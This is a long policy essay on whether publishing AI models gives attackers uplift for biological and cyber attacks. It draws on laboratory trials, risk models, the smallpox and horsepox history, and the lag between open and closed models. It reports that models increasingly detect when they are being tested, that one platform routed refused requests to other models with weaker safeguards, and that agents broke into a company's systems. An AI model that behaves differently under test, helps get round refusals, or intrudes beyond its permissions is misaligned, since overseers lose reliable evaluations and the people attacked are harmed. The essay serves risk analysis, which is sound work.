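Treating each stage as either a success or a failure causes other problems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its models do this, and so miss cases in which an attacker partly succeeds at one stage and finds a later one harder as a result. It also discusses models that assume attackers always succeed at an early stage, such as gathering information about the target. By the 1/p limit, AI cannot raise a chance of success that is already 1. But better information might help an attacker avoid the target's anti-virus software later, so the analyst has to add the benefit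 at that later stage. The same may be true of an AI model that explains the biological literature. If it also tells someone why their experiment failed, it improves the laboratory stage, and the assumption that the release only raises one stage's chance from 0.5 to 0.9 is wrong.

A failed stage does not have to end the attack either. In one version of Kremer's theory, firms can spot a mistake before wasting more work on the product, as when Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done the rest acceptably. An attacker who notices a failure may likewise be able to try again. A second independent attempt at the laboratory stage would raise its chance of success from 0.05 to 0.0975, nearly doubling the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Knowing whether a step has worked is therefore valuable in itself, although someone who lacks the skill may fail the same way again.

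The models so far also omit the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separately estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do, then combines these into an overall estimate. With 1,000 independent attempts at the invented attack, we should expect 4.5 successes before publication and 8.1 afterwards. If publication also raised the number of attempts to 1,500, we should expect about 12 successes, or 2.7 times the original number.

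More people may well try if success looks more likely, as Gopal and colleagues suggested. But would-be attackers respond to what they believe about their chances, and few of them could tell a 0.45% chance from a 0.81% chance. They also go through the stages in order, so a model that makes planning easy might attract many people who then fail in the laboratory. Attempts would then rise while the average chance of success fell. Without the model, some of those people might have turned to a more effective kind of violence. The effect on attempts could therefore be large or small, and for some releases it could reduce the harm.

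In cybercrime, the number of attempts may matter more than anything else. Anterola and colleagues calculate, for illustration, that public access to a highly capable model would add about $68 billion a year in harm. About $50 billion of this would come from simple, high-volume crimes such as phishing. They chose many of the inputs themselves and left out any help that the model gives defenders, so the total is not a forecast. If defenders cancelled out three quarters of the harm from the simple crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

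Severity can change the result even more. If a release makes a successful attack ten times as deadly but leaves the chance of success at 0.0045, expected deaths rise tenfold even though no stage becomes easier. A bottleneck claim is about whether attackers can succeed, so it can be correct without accounting for this increase.

Severity also explains why people argue over probabilities that would be negligible in most other contexts. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models able to significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these deaths come from an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% increase would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of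 100,000 requires a larger increase or a deadlier pandemic. The post calls its estimate very uncertain and says it depends a lot on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate the number of biological attacks or the harm from each one, because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to check an estimate against.

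## What attackers lack: trials, forecasts and misuse reports

How much an AI model helps an attacker depends on how far it raises the chance of success at each stage. Researchers first tested this for planning on paper, the easiest stage to study. In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. OpenAI's participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The people with the model had no statistically significant advantage in either experiment, and Peppin and colleagues drew on such results when they called AI a future risk. But the participants only wrote plans or answered questions, so even a large advantage would not have shown that they could do anything in a laboratory.

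### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do in a laboratory with and without language models. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The first group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

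The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to pipette accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Hong and colleagues told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocol or teacher. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked.

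The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The people with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, though this comparison leaves out everyone who gave up. The people with models also got the cells growing about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step.

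These details do not fit well with the usual account of tacit knowledge. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells look healthy, which people supposedly learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without AI learned to do it from the internet, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Assembling DNA depends much more on information, since participants had to work out which fragments and materials to use, and the models often gave wrong answers about this. Participants with models requested their materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Sandbrink had expected AI to help little with manual skills and more with gaps in the instructions. In this trial, the novices got better help with growing cells, a manual task, than with assembling DNA, where they needed correct information.

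### What nine successes can tell us

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is between four successes and five. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would succeed. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. When so few people succeed, a trial of this size can miss a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference, so the most likely result would still have been "no significant difference".

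After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62, and put the probability that the models helped at about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after the main one had turned out to be so uninformative, the result is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding of uplift.

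Hong and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. We can't calculate this ratio by cubing 1.42, which would give almost 3, because the models helped with some tasks more than others, and someone who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next.

The trial's raw counts give a rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about ten percentage points worse with a model to about seven points better. If mid-2025 models had enabled another tenth of these novices to finish, the trial would probably have shown it. But smaller effects could still matter a great deal. If a model raised the share of some large population who can do the work from 1% to 2%, the number of capable people would double. In a trial of this size, we would expect about one success in each group, which is too few to reveal the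 difference.

The trial may overstate what an attacker could do, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were paid to attend. They did not have to obtain materials, avoid attention or join the separate tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks. The trial may also understate what AI could do, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. However, heavier use of the models was not associated with greater success, so it isn't clear that using them more would have helped. Over the eight weeks, participants with access became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

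The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance and say that the funders had no authority over its design.

No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites this one for the effect of AI on novices in the laboratory. Transformer reported in February that the leading companies were investing in their own laboratory trials. Until someone publishes one, the best experiment on this question covers models more than a year old.

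### Better answers on a screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biological problems, with or without language models of about the same generation. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

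The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The groups were also small. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, and 47 people who could program took the longer computing tasks, usually one each. But these limitations can't easily explain a fourfold difference, and the whole interval is well above 1.

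Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices working with models. The novices failed to get the best out of the models, or overruled them when they were right. So novices seem to lack skill in using AI as well as skill in the laboratory. Most of them (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards.

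One of the models available in the laboratory trial was OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test of troubleshooting. If novices had mainly lacked that kind of knowledge, access to o3 should have made a striking difference to their laboratory work, and it did not. This is the best evidence yet that such knowledge is not the main bottleneck for novices. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such tests in expert language, and that a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Trained people don't have these two problems, so the evidence is limited to novices.

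### Open weights and the developers' own thresholds

An attacker can use an open-weight model without a company's permission, so it matters whether these models are as capable as closed ones. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's tests of several open-weight models, said in an interview published by RAND that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She also said that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway, and that testing the risk across the whole pathway is very hard.

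RAND's study tested models, not people, so it does not show that anyone could carry out an attack with the models' answers. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), Guerra says that biological capabilities are advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

For most open models, nobody has published even this much evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to weights that anyone can alter. It reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one family met all four standards and most met none.

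Companies with closed models publish more, usually a judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold of danger. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It did not think the model needed the next level, but said it was unsure how uplift measured in a test translates into real-world uplift.

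These judgements are not measurements of uplift. When Anthropic first used its Level 3 protections, for Claude Opus 4, it called this "a precautionary decision". The judgements are also hard to check, for two reasons. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their answers may not reflect what they can do. And a bottleneck claim requires knowing who the attackers are and what they need, but according to Transformer, Anthropic admits that its understanding of both is limited, partly because governments keep some of the relevant information secret.

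The companies have also been shifting their attention from novices to people with training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. In its newer models, Anthropic also restricts a wide range of dual-use research, because these models can do much more complex work.

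### From test results to expected deaths

Suppose that a trial did find uplift. A government would still want to know how many more attacks to expect. Luca Righetti, the author of GovAI's report on bioterrorism and later a senior author of the laboratory trial, built a model to answer this for one kind of attack. He considers a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five acting without an organisation, who makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths in a year is

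A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money. L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police and the screening of DNA orders. R is the share who would try in a given year, E the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and D the number of deaths if it does.

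Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the other, AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. The table shows his central estimates for three of the inputs, before and after AI passes these tests. The last column is their product, the number of people per year who would both try and have the laboratory ability.

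| Group | Number of people (A) | Could make a virus (L) | Would try, per million per year (R) | A × L × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

Before AI, people with doctorates make up about half of the total in the last column, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, they make up about a tenth, and graduates without doctorates make up most of the rest. So the estimates support Amodei's worry about AI spreading ability to people who now lack it, but only if AI enables as many of them as Righetti assumes. Righetti also assumes that more people without doctorates would try.

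With the other inputs included, he estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people identify dangerous viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

These numbers are much less precise than they look. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. They agreed with him about the present risk but expected deaths to rise to only 8,000, with a range from 550 to 250,000. So they expected AI to add about 6,000 deaths a year, compared with his 12,000. Those estimates are close given the ranges, but the agreement may not be very reassuring because the reviewers gave their estimates after seeing his analysis. He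 rates the public evidence as weak for three of the six inputs: laboratory success, the wish to attack, and the chance of starting an epidemic.

The model is still useful for seeing what a trial result would imply. The rough interval from the laboratory trial does not reach the ten points in Righetti's first test. The tasks were different and the trial was a month shorter, but it seems likely that the AI models of mid-2025 would have failed that test. Even so, their effect may not have been negligible. If we multiply every group's chance of laboratory success by the trial's estimate of 1.32 and change nothing else, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to about 2,600 a year. Given the interval around that estimate, the change could be anything from 600 fewer deaths a year to 2,700 more. This calculation uses both sources beyond their intended scope, since no one in the trial had a doctorate. But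 a developer who treats a null result as permission to release is relying on the true effect being in the lower half of that range.

Righetti's work on persistence bears on an earlier doubt about Amodei's loner. Using past plots and a survey, he estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. Most would-be attackers would therefore give up long before they had learned the laboratory skills without AI. An AI model would have to shorten the work greatly to help them much, which is a point in favour of release. But a model that did so would help the many people who now give up early.

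The experts he interviewed also gave little support to the idea of a single bottleneck. Many said that no single technical step would currently stop every attempt, and that removing any one step would not make every attempt succeed.

### When advice replaces a contact

The evidence so far has concerned technical ability, but GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* considers how AI advice could also help plotters avoid detection. Some people who plan bombings get guidance online from other terrorists, who answer their questions and help them when something goes wrong. These contacts also put the plotter at risk, because the police may be watching one of them or posing as one. The police foil a large fraction of bomb plots. A plotter who can ask an AI model instead may need fewer contacts and become harder to catch.

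A trial that measures only whether people can build a device would find no uplift from a model that helps them only by making detection less likely. Suppose plotters have a 50% chance of building a working device and a 20% chance of escaping detection, so 10% of plots succeed. An AI model gives them no better advice than their contacts did, but it lets them avoid those contacts, which raises their chance of escaping detection to 30%. Now 15% of plots succeed, 1.5 times as many as before.

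This is a serious problem for the release argument, because premises 2 and 3 treat X as supplying some inputs and not others. If a model full of instructions replaces a person who would have given the plotter away, it also helps the plotter avoid the police. The model could therefore be harmful even where instructions are plentiful and plotters are short of ways to avoid the police. GovAI describes its review of past cases as preliminary and does not estimate how large this effect is.

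The risk of detection also depends on whether the model's weights are open. A plotter who consults a closed model instead of a human contact can still be reported, since the company can read the requests and tell the police. If the plotter runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else sees the requests. Publishing the weights could therefore make plotters harder to detect, even if the open and closed models gave identical advice.

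### What Anthropic saw its users do

Through this kind of monitoring, Anthropic found five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development, which it disclosed in its September report. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company also found about 35 "distinct research efforts" of potential concern in 30 days of activity.

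The users in the five cases were working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm, and said that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but cannot show that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Much of this work is dual use, since research on how a virus might become more dangerous can also help scientists recognise a natural strain that is about to become more dangerous.

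*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the cases. In one, someone asked for help with a grant application to study how to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and a classifier blocked the request. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The work seemed to be in early planning.

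The thousands of messages suggest that a trained scientist found even the weaker models worth using. We cannot tell how much the models added, because we do not know how the work would have gone without them. The scientist might have read the same papers and asked a colleague the same questions. We also cannot infer from a few notable cases chosen by the company how common such use is, or whether terrorists are trying anything similar.

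The request for help with the grant application came through a platform that helped users get round Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. After Anthropic closed the accounts, the operator came back under new identities. This supports the availability claim, at least for people with some organisation behind them, because a refusal from one developer may only send them to another. It equally supports the view that each permissive model makes the other models' safeguards less effective.

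Nobody could have written a report like this about an open-weight model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic saw the misuse partly because its models are closed. So even if we know of more misuse of closed models than of open ones, we should not infer that attackers prefer closed models.

### Trained people and groups

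Most of the controlled evidence is about novices working alone. It makes sense to study novices, who are the largest group and easy to recruit, but AI may help them least. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to misuse their models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing details and poor strategic judgement. The September review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible but unproven. Hong and colleagues found no link between biological experience and the benefit of having a model, but nearly all of their participants had very little experience, so there was little variation to compare.

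For trained people, we mostly have tests of the models themselves. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether language models could operate specialised protein-design software, which usually takes an expert. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on every task that involved running the software. Most of the others could choose the right tool but often failed to run it properly. Among the humans who took one of the tests, those who had used such software before scored 0.94 on average, and those with minimal qualifications scored 0.72. A model that can run the software might therefore be most useful to biologists who know what they want from it but have never used it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that testing the language model and the software separately may miss capabilities they have in combination.

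We know even less about organised groups, at least in biology. Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that their main difficulty was getting specialists to work together, and no trial has tested whether AI helps with that. The closest evidence comes from conventional weapons. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members already had the hardware and knew how to use it. They ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the work. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong.

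Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, and a language model can help with a missile's software much more easily than with a fermenter. But the case fits the release argument badly, because the group had materials, equipment, money and intent, and was short of engineers, the one input a language model can supply. A study of the average would-be rocket builder would have shown a lack of hardware, not this group's shortage of engineers.

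In biology, the corresponding people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone would be a small team with laboratory experience and a gap in its expertise, or Transformer's disgruntled virologist. OpenAI's 2024 experiment included biologists with doctorates but tested them only on written tasks, and no large trial seems to have compared such people's laboratory work with and without AI. Researchers could run one safely by giving doctoral students harmless tasks outside their specialism. More of them would finish than in a trial of novices, so the result would be easier to interpret.

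## Whether the missing input stays missing

A bottleneck claim describes what attackers lack at a particular moment, but publication is permanent. An obstacle with a 97% chance of lasting through any given year has slightly less than a 50% chance of lasting 24 years. About 24 years passed between the publication of the smallpox genome and the news that two scientists had made a close relative of the virus from mail-order DNA.

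### Why scientists published the smallpox genome

Smallpox stopped spreading in 1977, and by the end of 1983 all known samples of the virus were in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. Many countries wanted to destroy them, while some scientists feared losing the information they contained. Sequencing offered a compromise, and an expert committee of the World Health Organization favoured destroying the stocks once researchers had made enough progress with it, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). In May 1990 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, said that scientists could sequence the whole genome within three years. The committee then decided that the virus should be destroyed on 31 December 1993, as BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that year.

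In December 1993, *Potential virulence determinants in terminal regions of variola smallpox virus genome* (Massung, Esposito and colleagues) reported the complete sequence of a highly virulent strain, and the sequence went into a public database. The dispute at the time was about the frozen samples. One group of virologists wanted to destroy them so that terrorists couldn't get them. Another replied that terrorists could more easily get other, more effective biological weapons. BioWorld's account of the dispute mentions no objection to publishing the sequence.

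This was reasonable in 1993. Nobody had yet made an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, so an attacker with the sequence still needed the virus, and the known samples were in two guarded laboratories. WHO's 1994 rules fitted this situation by barring any other laboratory from holding more than 20% of the genome as physical DNA, while letting anyone read the whole sequence.

The destruction never happened. Officials postponed it in 1993, partly because the genetic maps had not yielded enough information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox Virus Granted New Life*. Two more deadlines passed, and in April 1999 President Clinton decided to keep the American stock. Sequencing was supposed to make it possible to give up the virus, but by 2014 the published genomes had become an argument for keeping it. Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two colleagues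 argued that synthetic biology and the available sequences made it more feasible to re-create smallpox, so scientists needed more vaccine research before anyone destroyed the last live strains (The Scientist).

### Poliovirus and horsepox

In July 2002 researchers at the State University of New York announced that they had made poliovirus from mail-order DNA, using a sequence from a public database. The work took three years. Kushner writes in *A Pox on Us All* that the Pentagon funded it partly to find out whether terrorists could do the same. David Evans, a poxvirus specialist at the University of Alberta, saw it as "the writing on the wall" for people trying to eradicate smallpox. But poliovirus is far smaller than the smallpox virus, so one could still argue that smallpox was too difficult to make.

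Evans himself removed much of that doubt. Seth Lederman, whose company Tonix Pharmaceuticals wanted to develop a vaccine from horsepox, could not find a sample of the virus, which scientists believe is extinct in nature. So Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce made it from a published sequence and about $100,000 worth of commercial DNA. The news came out in July 2017 and the paper in January 2018. The German virologist Gerd Sutter had no doubt the same was possible with smallpox, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020).

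Lederman told Michigan Public (2018) that success had seemed so unlikely that "maybe we didn't spend as much time as you might think" on the implications, although the team was mindful of them and followed the regulations. This mistake is easy to make with a bottleneck, because when a project looks too hard to succeed, there seems little reason to ask what success would mean for anyone else.

Noyce and Evans (2018) note in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the price of gene synthesis had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. If the price of their horsepox DNA had followed that trend, the same order would have cost about $25 million a decade earlier, though the real figure may be quite different because long pieces of DNA cost more to assemble. Still, this suggests that money was once a serious obstacle and became a much smaller one without anyone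 publishing anything further about smallpox.

### Two readings of horsepox

Noyce and Evans argued that their paper told experts little, since the world is full of talented scientists "who do not need a blueprint". They also said the work was still difficult and required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, likewise did not think the likelihood that someone would re-create smallpox had changed much. He had been the academic editor of Noyce and Evans's paper, so he was also defending his own decision. Another virologist, Paul Duprex, said the result "shouldn't surprise anyone" (CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion*).

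Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that publishing the process for making horsepox made smallpox technically easier to make, and that the benefits did not justify this.

Both readings may be right about different people. Noyce and Evans's defence covers specialists and amateurs. It is less convincing for people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, such as trained biologists from neighbouring fields who might have been able to do the work but did not know whether it would succeed. Lederman had thought it probably wouldn't. Anyone considering a similar project after 2017 knew that it could work and roughly what the DNA would cost.

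On the first reading, the horsepox paper added little because earlier publications had already given experts most of what they needed. Those included the genomes, which scientists published before anyone could build a virus from them. A series of papers can therefore make an attack possible even if each looks harmless when it appears. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, use the controversy to examine how hard it is to forecast what a discovery will lead to.

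### What open genomes have been good for

The smallpox sequences did have benefits. WHO's *Variola virus genomics* reports that eight newly sequenced strains were rather alike. If smallpox returned, doctors should therefore not need a wide range of tests and drugs, and differences between strains should not be a major problem for vaccines. Companies that make DNA also need the sequences of regulated pathogens because they check orders against them.

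Secrecy can also hide that a danger is smaller than it looks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its sequence because existing antitoxins seemed not to work against it. When other laboratories got samples, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins. If the sequence had been public, someone might have found the mistake sooner.

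The benefits claimed for horsepox look weaker. The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) reported that the virus protected mice. Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018) found a weak scientific case for a horsepox-based smallpox vaccine and an even weaker business case.

It is hard to say whether publishing the smallpox genome was a mistake. Nobody is known to have made smallpox from it, and even Gopal and colleagues think the virus is largely out of reach for non-state actors. But the reason has changed since 1993, when attackers lacked the virus itself. Stewart argues in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the main barrier is now expertise, and that AI threatens to remove that too. In both periods people could truthfully say that the genome was not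 the bottleneck, but the claim depended on a different missing input each time.

### A published model in a changing world

Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to consider the hazard they forecast as well as the present one, for example when misuse depends on a technique that will soon become much cheaper. The same advice applies to AI models, because people keep finding ways to improve what they can do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success in finding software flaws partly to more capable models and partly to better techniques for directing and combining them. Such techniques can make existing models more useful, including those whose weights are already public.

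Services around a model can improve as well. Stewart notes that the US government's AI Action Plan recommends investment in automated laboratories that customers can use over the internet. If an attacker's bottleneck is laboratory skill, a model that can only give advice may not help much today. The same weights could be more dangerous in a few years if the model can send instructions to a laboratory that does the work.

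The permanence of a release is less worrying for model weights than for a genome, because attackers will usually abandon an old model when a better one appears, while the smallpox sequence will never go out of date. If developers keep publishing better models, the extra danger from any one set of weights may last only until the next release. Permanence matters most if developers or governments later decide that new models are too dangerous to publish. The last model released before that decision would remain the best one available to attackers, perhaps for years, while the tools and services around it kept improving.

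### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far the best open-weight model lagged by finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if an open model had to score higher than a closed one to count as having caught up.

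In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of two open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a more recent estimate for cyber capabilities, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

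| Source and subject | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

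The methods differ, so the table does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The gap may also be larger than these figures suggest. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

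### What a few months are worth

A supporter of release can argue from these figures that withholding achieves little. If someone else will publish an equally capable model within months, the developer gives up the benefits of openness in exchange for a short delay. But AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards.

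In software, defenders can do a lot in that time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). At April's rate, a four-month lead would let Mozilla fix as many bugs as it previously would have in almost five years. The bugs would presumably become harder to find, and few organisations have Mozilla's resources, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* optimistically predicts that defenders can win "decisively".

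A fix protects nobody until people install it, though. According to jyn's *a year to fix security*, getting people to install fixes is the hard part that remains. Mozilla usually keeps the details of a bug private for several months after fixing it, to protect people who are slow to update. But an attacker can work out the flaw by studying the fix.

Turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away". Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks by itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is an open model, so attackers can use it too. This also weakens the usual case for disclosing software flaws, which assumes that defenders have time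 to install the fix.

The preparation time is useful mainly to defenders who are allowed to use a company's best model. Others may depend on open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A critic quoted in the same article objected that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a gang can.

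Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. It delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may have been enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but it is much shorter than the months Mozilla usually gives people to update.

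### Biology and software

A defender of release can say that people who want to attack with biological weapons lack materials, equipment or laboratory skill. Most of these barriers have little counterpart in cyber attacks. Lewis and colleagues observe that, even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

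A cyber attacker still needs a target, a computer and a little money. In AISI's tests, a long attempted attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with a closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The networks had no active defenders, so an attack on a well-protected company would be harder. Even so, most people mainly lack skill, which the models supply. A bottleneck claim about cyber attacks may therefore stop being true as soon as someone publishes a better model.

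In biology, someone with a better model still has to grow cells and handle materials, and this practical work could remain an obstacle through several generations of models. But a delay of a few months would help defenders less, because they need far longer to develop and distribute countermeasures. The lag between open and closed models is therefore probably more useful against cyber attacks, even though a pandemic could do far more harm.

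### Obstacles that last, and new ones

Some obstacles last much longer than people expect, as the need for tacit knowledge has in biology. Sixteen years after poliovirus was synthesized in 2002, Noyce and Evans still thought that making a poxvirus required skills few people had. Withholding all of virology in 2002, in the belief that terrorists would soon master it, would have sacrificed a great deal of medical research for very little gain in security.

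The smallpox case suggests that whether an input stays missing depends on what kind of input it is. DNA became much cheaper, and an attacker can buy it. Laboratory skill has remained an obstacle for longer because it takes practice. A model could take over much of the work that requires software expertise, which had also looked like a lasting obstacle, because all of that work happens on a computer. If this pattern holds, laboratory skill will remain an obstacle until machines can do the laboratory work, and when that will happen is harder to forecast than a price.

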